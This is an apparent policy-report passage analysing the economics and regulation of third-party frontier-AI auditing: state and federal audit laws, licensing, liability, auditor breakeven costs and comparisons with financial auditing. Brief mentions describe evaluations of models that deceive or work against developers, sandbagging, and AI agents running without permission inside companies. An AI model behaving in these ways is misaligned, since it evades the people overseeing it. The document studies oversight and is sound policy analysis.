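A law that makes developers buy audits gives auditors customers. The same law usually defines who counts as an auditor, and that definition can keep out new firms that could do the work. By early December 2026, lawmakers had written many rules about auditors but had created little demand for audits.

Illinois is the only US state that makes large developers pay for a yearly independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California passed two laws on auditors in September 2026, but neither makes a developer hire one. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) mentions a Virginia law on independent verification organizations (IVOs) that also imposes no requirements. The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) commits its signatories to outside evaluations. The FRONTIER Act,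 a bill in Congress, would go further than any of these.

| Law or text | Who needs an audit | From when | What the auditor must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (law) | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year | January 2028, then yearly | Competence in frontier AI safety; no financial interest in the developer |
| California SB 813 (law) | Nobody | State criteria due by January 2028 | Expertise, methods and independence, to win designation as an IVO |
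| California AB 1405 (law) | Nobody, but it governs audits of compliance with state law | January 2029 | Registration, a written procedure and independence |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Signatories whose models pose systemic risks | August 2025 | Expertise in the risk, experience of testing models, good information security |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Large developers, with extra assessments for the largest | Within a year of enactment for the basic audit | Competence for the basic audit; a federal licence for the extra assessments |

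Six technology companies also signed a White House accord in September 2026 that calls for an outside auditor, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a new audit firm would be unwise to rely on it for income.

### Illinois makes developers buy audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to ISACo's *Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Legislation* (2026). It applies to companies that pass the revenue threshold and have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations. These companies have to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage.

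Under Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" and assesses its internal controls. The developer writes the framework it is audited against, so it could pass by following a weak one.

The law requires the auditor to have experience of "employing or contracting with" people who understand the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm could probably meet that condition by contracting a few specialists. A technical start-up has the specialists but must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards", and auditors have not yet settled what those are for frontier AI. The law creates no licence or list of approved auditors, so the developer first judges whether a firm is good enough. A developer that fears a challenge from the state's attorney general will probably choose a well-known firm.

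The chosen auditor gets a legal right to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The law doesn't expressly mention interviews with staff. The developer may restrict copying and note-taking or insist that the auditor read everything on the developer's premises, which could stop the auditor from running its own AI tools on the files.

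Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the audit's result. The law doesn't define "financial interest". Shares would count, but it is less clear whether a large consulting contract or a gift of computing credits would.

The Illinois market will be small. Suppose eight developers qualify and each buys one audit a year for $600,000, for a total of $4.8 million. The hypothetical audit firm described earlier needs ten audits a year to break even at that price. Even if it won all eight, each would cost it $650,000 to carry out. If four such firms did two audits each, each audit would cost $1.4 million. So this law alone could hardly support several specialist firms unless they charge more, use AI tools to cut their fixed costs, or sell other services too.

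Developers also have little legal reason to buy a deep audit. A developer that skips the audit faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. That is more than an AAL-1 audit costs, but the top two levels cost several million dollars a year. The law doesn't specify a level of assurance, so a developer that cares only about the fine will buy the cheapest audit the attorney general will accept.

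### California certifies and registers auditors

SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how an organisation can become an independent verification organisation (IVO). Applicants must describe their qualifications, tests and methods, and the agency must consider their expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. Universities and non-profits can apply. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO, for reasons including misleading reports and cybersecurity lapses. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text.

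The law explicitly makes engaging an IVO voluntary for developers. Designation could still help an unknown firm by showing a developer or an insurer that the state had examined its methods. That benefit will depend on the criteria. If the agency asks for a list of past frontier audits, designation will mostly confirm the standing of firms that have already done such audits. A new firm has a fair chance of being designated if the agency instead examines the staff's skills and tests the methods.

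AB 1405 has more power to keep auditors out of the market. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The term means an audit of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law, so it covers far more than frontier AI. It would probably include a check that OpenAI follows the framework California law requires, but not a test of how well a model can hack.

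Registering looks easy. A firm submits its contact details, any accreditations, a description of up to 500 words and a standard operating procedure. The procedure must explain the basis for any claim that the firm's methods are accurate, so a firm that advertises the accuracy of its AI tools would have to justify that claim. Results from tests with planted flaws would be good evidence. The state doesn't examine applicants and must publish a notice that registration isn't an endorsement, so registering will do little to help an unknown firm prove its quality.

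The fee could be a bigger obstacle than the form. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. If fees covered all of that, each auditor would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year if 100 registered, or $10,000 to $20,000 if 500 did. The estimate is for an earlier version of the bill, and the final law only caps fees at reasonable costs, so the legislature could subsidise them.

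The independence rules will also affect new firms more than large ones. An auditor can't assign anyone who worked on the subject of the audit for the developer in the previous 12 months. Suppose four safety researchers leave OpenAI to start an audit firm. They couldn't audit their old work for a year, and the firm would have nobody else to send, while a large firm could assign other staff. An auditor also can't assess controls that it designed or operated for the client, which could apply to evaluators that sell monitoring products. Both rules are sensible, since people rarely judge their own recent work harshly, but a small firm has fewer ways to comply.

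Licensed accountants still have to register, but the law treats them as meeting its rules on reports and independence if they follow their own profession's standards. The California Board of Accountancy receives complaints about them. Accounting firms therefore don't have to run two sets of procedures, while a start-up has to build its procedures from nothing. The profession's rules are not lax, but neither they nor the law's own rules ensure that an accountant can tell whether a model is sandbagging.

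Governor Newsom's expert group on embedded evaluators was due to report in November 2026, but a recommendation alone would not create any customers.

### What the FRONTIER Act would add

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It was in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027. The bill deals with the market for auditors in more detail than any of the laws that have passed.

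The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would set two tiers of requirements. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own framework, much as in Illinois. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to retain a licensed IVO, which would judge whether the framework is good enough and report at least every six months.

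The terms of access are better than in Illinois. An IVO could demand to see records and systems and to talk to staff, and would have to report any serious limit on what it saw. Its findings could also have consequences, which the campaigners against evaluations say are missing now. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could order the developer to stop using the model.

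To get a licence, a firm would submit a plan covering its tests, its staff's qualifications, its subcontractors and how it would keep its methods up to date. The bill doesn't list previous audits among these requirements, so a new firm with excellent staff could apply. But the government would have to find every part of the plan "adequate to ensure" that the models the firm assesses are acceptably safe. If UK AISI is right that nobody can yet certify a system as safe, a strict reading of this standard would exclude everyone. Officials might feel more comfortable relaxing it for a famous applicant.

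A statement in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* says that the bill focuses on a "handful" of developers and spares start-ups. That would keep costs down for small AI companies, but it would also leave a new auditor with few possible clients.

### When there is no qualified auditor

A duty to hire an auditor works badly if too few auditors exist, and the three texts that impose one deal with a shortage differently. The EU code requires a developer to look for qualified outside evaluators early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. If the developer can't find any, it may go ahead without them, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. It can also skip outside evaluation for a model that is at least as safe as one it has already assessed.

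The EU exemption is reasonable for a young field, since an audit by unqualified people could be worse than none. But the developer judges who is qualified, so one that doesn't want to be tested could set high requirements, reject the new firms that apply and then report that it found no qualified auditor.

Illinois has no such exemption. A developer that can't find an auditor by 2028 risks a fine, which gives the few available auditors a lot of bargaining power over price and access. High prices would attract new firms, but some of them might be bad, and a desperate developer would have a reason to hire them.

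The FRONTIER Act would require developers to hire an IVO starting up to a year after the government licenses the first one with room for a client. Developers wouldn't have to hire an IVO when none was available, but founders would have to build a firm and get a licence before any developer had to hire one. If a team of eight costs $2 million a year and the process takes 18 months, investors or donors would have to risk $3 million before then.

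### The case for and against licensing

Supporters of licensing say it stops auditors from approving whatever their clients do, because a firm that does so can lose its whole business. In the earlier example, the start-up profited from softening its report unless the chance of exposure was above 30%. If exposure also meant losing a licence worth $4 million in future profits, that threshold would fall to 6%, the same as for the established firm. A licence could therefore make a newcomer's reports nearly as credible as a big firm's.

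Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argues that licensing also copes better with fast change, because Congress wouldn't have to write technical standards into law if verifiers could update their methods as models improve. Fathom expects the bill to create the competitive market of verifiers that it has argued for.

These benefits depend on the government being willing to revoke licences. Gujarat's regulator could decertify pollution auditors, yet their audits were often false. The threat of losing a licence is weakest when there are few auditors, because removing one could leave its clients without a verifier. So licensing works well only if new firms enter the market, and those firms need a licence to win trust.

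The main argument against licensing is its fixed cost. If a firm must spend $500,000 a year on lawyers, records and secure systems to stay licensed, that adds $250,000 to each audit for a firm that does two a year and $50,000 for one that does ten. AI tools could reduce the paperwork, but they can't make the government decide faster.

Opponents also worry about who writes the rules. SB 813 requires working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts, but the agency only has to consult auditors "as appropriate". The agency must also try to align its criteria with existing audit standards, which could save established firms from duplicate work but could also force everyone to follow accounting firms' habits. The California Chamber of Commerce instead called the registry "premature", saying there were no objective standards to audit against, according to Citizen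 Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025), an AI-generated summary of a hearing.

Standards can also go out of date before anyone revises them. METR's hardest tasks stopped giving reliable results for the best models within months, whereas AB 1405 allows more than two years just to set up a registry. The FRONTIER Act would let the government revoke an IVO's licence if technology made its methods obsolete. That should prevent stale audits, but the auditor would have to pay for new tests, and a small firm may not be able to afford a new set every year.

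### Claims larger than the fee

An auditor that misses a dangerous flaw could face lawsuits from the developer, from customers who relied on its report, or from people the model harmed. American courts have long worried that this kind of liability could be open-ended. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to make an accounting firm pay a lender that had relied on its careless work. Otherwise, the court said, accountants might owe "an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Other states have different rules on who can sue, and courts may be more sympathetic to an injured person than to a lender.

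Illinois's audit law gives private citizens no new right to sue, but it leaves every existing legal duty in place.

If an AAL-1 audit of a risky developer had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a successful $1 billion claim, the expected claim would be $1 million, well above the $600,000 fee. An auditor that could pay such a claim should either charge much more or turn the client down, and the riskiest developers would then have the most trouble finding an auditor.

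A small firm with $2 million can lose only that, even if it is liable for $1 billion, so its expected loss from the same audit is $2,000. A founder who has spent years building the firm may still refuse the work, but a careless founder will take it, and if the worst happens, the victims will recover almost nothing. Unlimited liability could therefore drive away careful auditors and leave the market to careless ones. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer would charge a careless firm more, but insurers have little experience on which to base their prices.

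### Safe harbours

A conditional safe harbour would protect an auditor from lawsuits only if it had followed certain steps, such as testing what the rules require, reporting the limits of its access and keeping its records. The FRONTIER Act would give licensed IVOs much broader protection. Nobody could sue an IVO over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the claimant would have to prove by "clear and convincing evidence". Property owners couldn't claim anything from an IVO whose deliberate misconduct led to a billion-dollar loss but no injuries.

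The immunity would also leave out the newest firms, which would probably begin by doing yearly compliance audits or subcontracting for an IVO. It covers licensed IVOs but not compliance auditors, who need no licence. Subcontractors would take on all of an IVO's obligations, but the bill doesn't clearly extend the immunity to them.

A rough calculation shows how the different rules might affect an auditor's care. Suppose an extra check costs $50,000 and cuts the chance of missing a disastrous flaw from 2% to 1%. Victims could then claim $10 million from the auditor, if it has that much. For a firm interested only in money, the expected cost of doing or skipping the check would be:

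| Rule | Firm able to pay $10 million | Firm able to pay only $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Full liability | Do it: $150,000; skip it: $200,000 | Do it: $70,000; skip it: $40,000 |
| Full immunity | Do it: $50,000; skip it: $0 | Do it: $50,000; skip it: $0 |
| Safe harbour if it does the check | Do it: $50,000; skip it: $200,000 | Do it: $50,000; skip it: $40,000 |
| The same safe harbour, plus inspections | Do it: $50,000; skip it: $400,000 | Do it: $50,000; skip it: $240,000 |

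In the last row, an inspector has a 20% chance of noticing a skipped check, and the auditor would then lose a licence worth $1 million. On these invented figures, a conditional safe harbour works better than immunity for the richer firm and makes careful work cheaper than full liability does. It isn't quite enough for the small firm, which has too little to lose in court. Inspections change that because they can catch a skipped check before a disaster. A weakness of both rules is that auditors might do only what the conditions list.

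Critics object that safe harbours could leave nobody liable. An early draft of SB 813 might have protected developers of certified models, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. If another law had also protected the auditor, someone harmed by a certified model could have had no one to sue. The developer would also have had less reason to fix problems its auditor missed.

The objection is strong if the law protects both sides, but much weaker if it protects only the auditor, because a developer controls the model and can usually pay far more than its auditor. California dropped the early approach. Under the final SB 813, a court may consider that an audit took place, but the audit is "not conclusive". The FRONTIER Act's section on IVOs also gives developers no matching immunity. A fair compromise for new auditors might be a conditional safe harbour, or a cap on damages low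 enough to insure, with the developer fully liable for the rest. Germany already caps what company auditors owe for ordinary negligence.

### An auditor of auditors

Accreditation is the lightest way to inspect auditors. A private or public body checks that an auditor follows a published standard and can later withdraw its approval. Many testing laboratories are already accredited this way under international standards. A more detailed version of AEF-1 could become the basis for a similar scheme for AI auditors.

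The PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US-listed companies, has more power. Congress created it in 2002 after the Enron scandal. It registers audit firms, sets standards, reviews the files from finished audits, and can fine or ban firms. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and most others at least once every three years.

This kind of oversight can reduce the number of auditors. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found that more than 600 small auditors stopped auditing listed companies between 2001 and 2008. Those that left tended to be lower quality than those that stayed, so investors may not have lost much. But the accounting market could spare hundreds of small firms, whereas AI has only a few specialist evaluators, and losing even two good ones would harm the market.

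New AI auditors would find the PCAOB's funding model less burdensome than that of California's registry, because AB 1405 charges the auditors. Listed companies and brokers pay most of the PCAOB's costs, so a small audit firm doesn't have to. Illinois similarly charges developers for the cost of administering its law.

With so few frontier developers, a new board could inspect every audit instead of a sample, but it would need its own experts and would have to recruit them from the same few hundred people as the auditors. The FRONTIER Act suggests a way around this. The government could order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings and give the job to another licensed firm. A newcomer with a provisional licence could do this work on a narrow subject, such as biological risks, and build a record without a developer having to choose it first. The bill does not yet include a provisional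 licence, but it would require a yearly report to Congress on barriers to entry, which could recommend one.

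## Who has entered the market and what a new firm needs to survive

Several organisations have entered the market or grown quickly since 2024, but none appears to have completed a full frontier AI audit. Most fund themselves through donations, investment or sales of another product. A firm that relied on audit fees alone might need about ten clients to cover its costs, and there may not be ten frontier developers willing to hire it.

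### Staff and money

METR's funding has grown much faster than its staff. It had 20 employees in March 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, and about 30 two years later, according to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026). In October 2026 it had fewer than 50 full-time staff, CNBC reports. METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024. In August 2026 it announced that it had secured about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months.

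The two sums aren't directly comparable, because donors may pay a commitment over several years. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a group of donors. That was more than METR's total contributions for that year, so some of it must have counted towards other years. If METR had 50 staff who each cost $500,000 a year, including overheads, $71 million would last a little under three years.

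Money was once a tighter limit on METR's hiring. In an older post, Barnes said fundraising partly constrained recruitment because AI companies had pushed up pay so much. By 2026 she was more worried about finding suitable people. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) argues that the verification market doesn't lack technical talent. Barnes and the article could both be right, since the article also says most of the experts work for AI developers. A start-up would have to hire them away without METR's donors or reputation.

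Investors have backed firms with a wider market. Vals AI builds benchmarks that test how well models do the work of lawyers, bankers and other professionals. It grew from 8 employees to about 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million in August. Krishnan (2026), who runs the company, says in *Series A* that the deal valued it at $400 million, that revenue is eight times the figure for all of 2025, and that the number of customers has doubled. If those figures cover comparable periods, the average customer now pays about four times as much. Krishnan doesn't give the revenue in dollars, so the growth may have started from a small base.

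Gray Swan, a security company that grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University, raised $40 million. RegTech Analyst's *Gray Swan raises $40m to make AI deployment secure* reports that 11 recent system cards, the documents developers publish about new models, name the company as a security evaluator. Gray Swan plans to spend part of the money supporting businesses that use AI agents.

Apollo Research started with a grant (Open Philanthropy, *Apollo Research — Startup Funding*) and has since taken investors' money. It says it became a for-profit company because it expected demand to outgrow what a non-profit could serve (Apollo Research, 2026). It didn't disclose the size of its first investment round. In January 2026 Brundage and his co-authors put its staff at 15 to 20, so the six people it agreed to place inside OpenAI would have been about a third of its staff.

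Donors also give large sums to established research groups. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes commitments made in 2025 to FAR.AI, a safety research group. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. These grants show that tens of millions of dollars are available, but mostly to groups with a track record.

### Full audits, parts of audits and other products

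| Organisation | What it is | What it contributes to an audit |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Non-profit that lives on donations | Model tests, reviews of developers' risk reports, an incident investigation, embedded work |
| Apollo Research | For-profit company with a stated social purpose; also sells software that monitors AI agents | Tests of whether models deceive or work against their developers |
| Transluce | Non-profit research lab | A review of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
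| Goodfire | Company that sells tools for analysing the inside of models | Analysis of models during training |
| EquiStamp | Company that builds and runs evaluations | Individual tests, such as a harder cybersecurity benchmark |
| Vals AI | For-profit start-up that sells benchmarks | Scores on professional tasks, and newer tests of frontier risks |
| Faculty | Specialist AI business owned by Accenture | Tests of Anthropic's safeguards and its models' behaviour |

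METR's Frontier Risk Report came closest to a full audit. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR studied whether AI agents inside these companies could start running without permission, and whether the companies could find and stop them. METR didn't set out to check everything else a full audit would cover, such as how well the companies prevent outsiders from misusing their models.

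METR, the best-known evaluator in the field, lists 22 assessments between March 2023 and September 2026, most of which cover a single model or a single company document. It published only seven of them in about the first nine months of 2026, even though it does not charge for assessments. Some of those seven were large projects.

Three of the 22 tested models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download, without involving any company. A new firm could build a track record in the same way, but nobody is obliged to pay for such work.

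A new firm also has to compete with evaluators that charge nothing. If METR will assess a model for free, a developer has little reason to pay a newcomer $1.5 million for similar work. The newcomer has to do work that METR doesn't do or has no time for. There is probably plenty of such work, since METR has few staff and concentrates on the risk that people lose control of AI systems. But as donations help non-profit evaluators grow, there may be less paid work for other firms.

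Selling another product can pay for evaluation staff, but it may also change what the firm does. Apollo Research says in *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) that evaluations are now its second research priority. It gives a scientific reason, which is that tests of today's models can't show what the next generation will do. It still runs evaluations often, and one of its older job advertisements describes a new round every couple of weeks on models from the major labs.

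An auditor with other income may find it easier to turn down a job than one that needs the next fee to pay its staff. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* records that the company declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

Investors can also create conflicts of interest. Goodfire raised $50 million in 2025 from investors including Anthropic. It now works inside OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, and would have a conflict if it assessed Anthropic. Vals AI's lead investor, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, has also invested in xAI. A strict ban on financial ties between auditors and developers could therefore exclude some of the firms that investors have been most willing to fund.

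### How many clients a firm needs

A firm breaks even when the money it makes on its audits covers its fixed costs. If each client buys one audit a year:

clients needed = fixed cost / (price − variable cost)

A second hypothetical firm, larger than the earlier one and selling deeper audits, has fixed costs of $6 million a year. It charges $1.5 million for each audit and spends $0.9 million doing it. That leaves $0.6 million per audit, so the firm needs 6 / 0.6 = 10 clients a year to cover its fixed costs.

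Suppose AI tools cut the firm's variable cost by 42%, as in the starting case of the earlier cost formula. The variable cost falls to $522,000, and the firm makes $978,000 on each audit. It then needs 6 / 0.978 = 6.1 clients, which rounds up to seven.

The firm may have to build those tools itself. If this raises its fixed costs to $9 million a year, it needs 9 / 0.978 = 9.2 clients, which rounds up to ten, as before. The firm is then no easier to start, even though AI has made each audit much cheaper.

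All these inputs are assumptions, but ten clients would be a lot in the real market. METR names only five developers with which it has run pilot risk assessments. A firm that won all five as clients would still lose money in the original case, because its audits would bring in $3 million after variable costs, half its fixed costs. With free tools, it would bring in $4.9 million and still lose about $1.1 million a year.

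A grant can close the gap. If donors give the firm *G* dollars a year, it needs (fixed cost − *G*) / (price − variable cost) clients. With a yearly grant of $3 million, the original firm needs five clients instead of ten, or four if it also has free tools. A donor who wants more auditors could therefore pay part of a new firm's fixed costs for a few years while the firm looks for clients.

Investors can cover early losses too, but they want the firm to grow. If they value an audit firm at ten times its yearly revenue, a valuation of $400 million requires $40 million in revenue, or about 27 audits a year at $1.5 million each. The few frontier developers are unlikely to buy that many from one firm, so investors will prefer companies such as Vals AI that can also sell to banks and law firms.

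### Open and proprietary tools

In the break-even example, AI tools help a new firm only if somebody else pays most of the cost of building them. Building its own tools saves a firm $378,000 per audit but costs $3 million a year, so the firm gains only if it does at least eight audits a year. A firm with 20 clients would save about $4.6 million a year after paying for the tools, while a firm with four would lose about $1.5 million.

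A new firm can use open tools to run its evaluations. METR has released Hawk, its platform for running many evaluations in the cloud, and says that others already use it, including at least one government unit. Vals AI has also made some of its testing software public. A new firm still needs engineers to run and adapt these tools. METR itself recently hired some of its best infrastructure contractors full-time.

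Firms could also split the cost of a private tool. If three firms like the one in the example each paid $1 million a year towards a shared $3 million tool, each would need eight clients. This would work best for software that organises transcripts or links findings to evidence, because it reveals little to a rival or to the company under audit.

Firms have better reasons to keep their test questions private than their software. Vals AI, for example, bases its scores on private test sets. Established firms keep some advantage even if all the software is free, because a newcomer can copy a rival's program for running tests and still lack good questions.

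### What happens when prices fall

Free tools also make it easier for rivals to cut their prices. If every auditor saves $378,000 per audit and competition lowers the price by the same amount, to about $1.12 million, each firm again makes $600,000 per audit and needs ten clients. The developers, or whoever else pays for audits, get the whole saving.

| Price of an audit | Clients needed without tools | Clients needed with free tools | Clients needed with the firm's own tools |
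|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 million | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| $1.3 million | 15 | 8 | 12 |
| $1.1 million | 30 | 11 | 16 |
| $0.9 million | No number is enough | 16 | 24 |

A firm without AI tools soon cannot compete. At $1.1 million per audit it would need 30 clients, and at $0.9 million it makes nothing on any audit. Established firms that refuse to use AI could therefore lose their place to newcomers. But a newcomer that joins a price war needs more clients each time the price drops, and the number of clients in the market hardly changes.

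Cheaper audits could attract more buyers. A smaller AI developer or a large bank might pay $500,000 for an audit that it wouldn't buy at $1.5 million. Frontier developers spend so much on AI that a lower price will probably make little difference to how many audits they buy.

New firms might do better to compete on something other than price. A specialist in biological risks, for example, could charge more than a general auditor if few others could do the work. But customers would need to recognise better work, and so far they have little information to judge it by.

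### Limits on income from one client

Accounting rules limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client. In the UK, a firm can't audit a listed company that is expected to regularly provide more than 10% of the firm's fee income. The limit for most unlisted companies is 15%. An international code for accountants also sets a 15% limit for clients of wide public interest, but allows a firm to exceed it for a few years if the firm tells the client's board and another accountant reviews the work.

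If AI auditors had to follow similar rules and all their clients paid the same fee, a firm would need at least 10 clients (1 / 0.10) to meet a 10% cap on the share of income from any one client, and at least seven (1 / 0.15 = 6.7) to meet a 15% cap. It would need more if one client paid more than the rest. For example, if one of seven clients paid $2 million and the others paid $1.5 million each, the largest client would provide 18% of the firm's income, which exceeds both caps.

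AI tools don't help a firm meet such a cap, because cheaper audits don't change each client's share of the firm's income. With free tools, the imaginary firm could cover its costs with seven clients, just enough to meet the 15% cap, but it would need three more to meet a 10% cap. Selling more audits to the same clients doesn't help either. Even without AI tools, the firm could cover its costs by doing ten audits a year for five developers, but each developer would provide 20% of its income.

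A cap on fees also does not limit other kinds of dependence, such as METR's use of free model access or a non-profit's reliance on one large donor.

### Ways to survive with few frontier clients

The most obvious solution is to find other customers. Suppose a firm audits three frontier developers for $1.5 million each. To keep each of them at 10% of its income, it needs $15 million in total revenue, so it has to earn $10.5 million elsewhere. Under a 15% cap, it needs $5.5 million from other customers. Frontier audits would then bring in less than half of the firm's income, 30% under the 10% cap and 45% under the 15% cap.

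The other work should use the same staff and tools. For example, a firm that tests frontier models for hacking ability could also test AI agents for banks. It would have to be more careful about selling products to AI developers. Apollo said it would offer its monitoring product first to companies at the frontier of AI agent development or use, and it may also evaluate some of those companies. A cap should count all income from a client, including product sales. Otherwise, a developer could pay a small audit fee and reward the auditor with a large software contract.

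Subcontracting lets a firm start with lower fixed costs. A hypothetical team of four that tests models for biological risks might have fixed costs of $1 million a year, charge a lead auditor $300,000 per job and spend $100,000 on each. It would need five jobs a year to break even, and the lead auditor would find the clients. Brundage and colleagues also suggest consortia, in which several organisations combine their expertise for an audit. If the members also shared secure offices and software, each would have lower fixed costs.

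A subcontractor could easily come to depend on one lead auditor for nearly all its income. A rule that only limited dependence on direct clients would treat this as worse than working for five developers, even though the lead auditor isn't the company under audit. A sensible rule would be based on which developers the money ultimately comes from. If all the subcontractor's jobs concerned OpenAI, it would have much the same reason to go easy on OpenAI as if OpenAI had paid it directly.

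Regulators could also set a higher cap for new firms. With a 30% cap, a firm would need only four equal clients, but it might not survive losing one. Regulators could allow the higher cap for three years, require the firm to publish each client's share of its income, and have a second auditor recheck some of its findings. That seems better than a strict 10% cap, which could leave the work to a few large companies that earn most of their money elsewhere.

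Large companies can easily meet such a cap. Accenture has more than 700,000 employees, so even a very large contract with Anthropic would be a tiny share of its income. But a partner at Accenture whose main client is Anthropic still has a reason to keep that client.

### What happened in financial auditing

The market for auditing large companies' accounts is highly concentrated. In 2019, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority found that the Big Four firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) audited 97% of the companies in the FTSE 350, an index of the largest companies on the London stock market. A 2008 US government study found that the same four firms audited 98% of US public companies with yearly revenue above $1 billion.

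Smaller accounting firms have had trouble winning audits of large companies, even though many of these firms are big businesses themselves. The UK's Competition Commission found in 2013 that mid-sized firms lacked the experience and reputation that large companies wanted in an auditor. Some banks' loan agreements required the borrower to use a Big Four firm. The Commission banned those clauses and made large companies invite bids for their audits at least every ten years.

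Six years later the Big Four still had almost the whole market. Companies changed auditors more often, but mostly moved from one Big Four firm to another. Challengers were often reluctant to bid because bidding was expensive and they seldom won. The Competition and Markets Authority then recommended that most FTSE 350 companies have two auditors who share responsibility for the result, at least one of them from outside the Big Four. A similar rule for AI developers would give a new firm experience and access, though the developer would pay for some duplicated work.

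The best-known study of AI in accounting firms also suggests that large firms have an advantage. Fedyk, Hodson and colleagues (2022), in *Is artificial intelligence improving the audit process?*, used more than 310,000 employees' CVs to estimate how much the 36 largest audit firms in the United States had invested in AI staff. They compared this with later changes in audit quality, fees and employment. An increase of one standard deviation in a firm's recent AI investment went with:

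- a 5.0% lower likelihood that a client would later have to restate its accounts
- a 0.9% fall in audit fees
- 3.6% fewer accounting staff after three years, and 7.1% fewer after four.

Clients seem to have received only a small part of the benefit as lower fees. A 0.9% cut would take $13,500 off a $1.5 million audit. The firms may have kept much of the saving or spent it on more AI. With so few competitors, they had little need to pass it on. This can't be settled from the study, because firms that invested more in AI may have differed from the others in ways the researchers couldn't fully measure.

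Fedyk and colleagues also interviewed 17 partners at the eight largest US firms and found that these firms developed AI centrally, with a few teams building tools for everyone else. This approach is cheapest per audit when a firm has thousands of clients. Spending on AI has grown since then. Bloomberg Law's *EY Arms Auditors With AI as Firm Aims to Sustain Quality Gains* (2025) reports that EY pledged $1.4 billion for AI worldwide. That is almost 20 times METR's $71 million in commitments.

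EY expected inspectors to find serious faults in fewer than 10% of its US audits in 2025, down from 28% in its previous published report. The firm credited the expected improvement mainly to standardising its work. It said the benefits of its newest AI tools would show up in later inspections, so the improvement is not yet evidence that AI makes audits better.

### Where the comparison fails

Fedyk and colleagues studied firms that were already large and used tools that predate today's AI agents, so their results don't show how much a modern start-up could save or whether it could win clients. The small effect on fees may understate what current tools can do, since a firm can now give AI agents whole tasks that once needed a person.

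Some of the Big Four's advantages matter less in auditing AI developers. A multinational company needs auditors who can visit subsidiaries in dozens of countries, but a frontier developer does most of its sensitive technical work in a few places. Large accounting firms would also have to hire or subcontract many of the same specialists a start-up needs. METR has far fewer staff than the accounting firms, yet Anthropic gave METR more access than it had given Faculty's team.

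In other ways, AI auditors have a harder start than accounting firms. A new accounting firm can audit small companies for years before it bids for a large one, because the law creates a steady supply of clients of every size. An AI auditor has few small frontier developers to practise on. Accounting firms can also use the same software for many years because accounting rules change slowly, while tests of frontier models may be out of date within months.

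Financial auditors also have a public record of some of their mistakes. When a company restates its accounts, investors learn that the original audit probably missed something, and researchers can compare audit firms' error rates. AI developers don't formally restate their safety claims, so a new auditor can't point to such a record and would have to rely on published results from tests with planted flaws.
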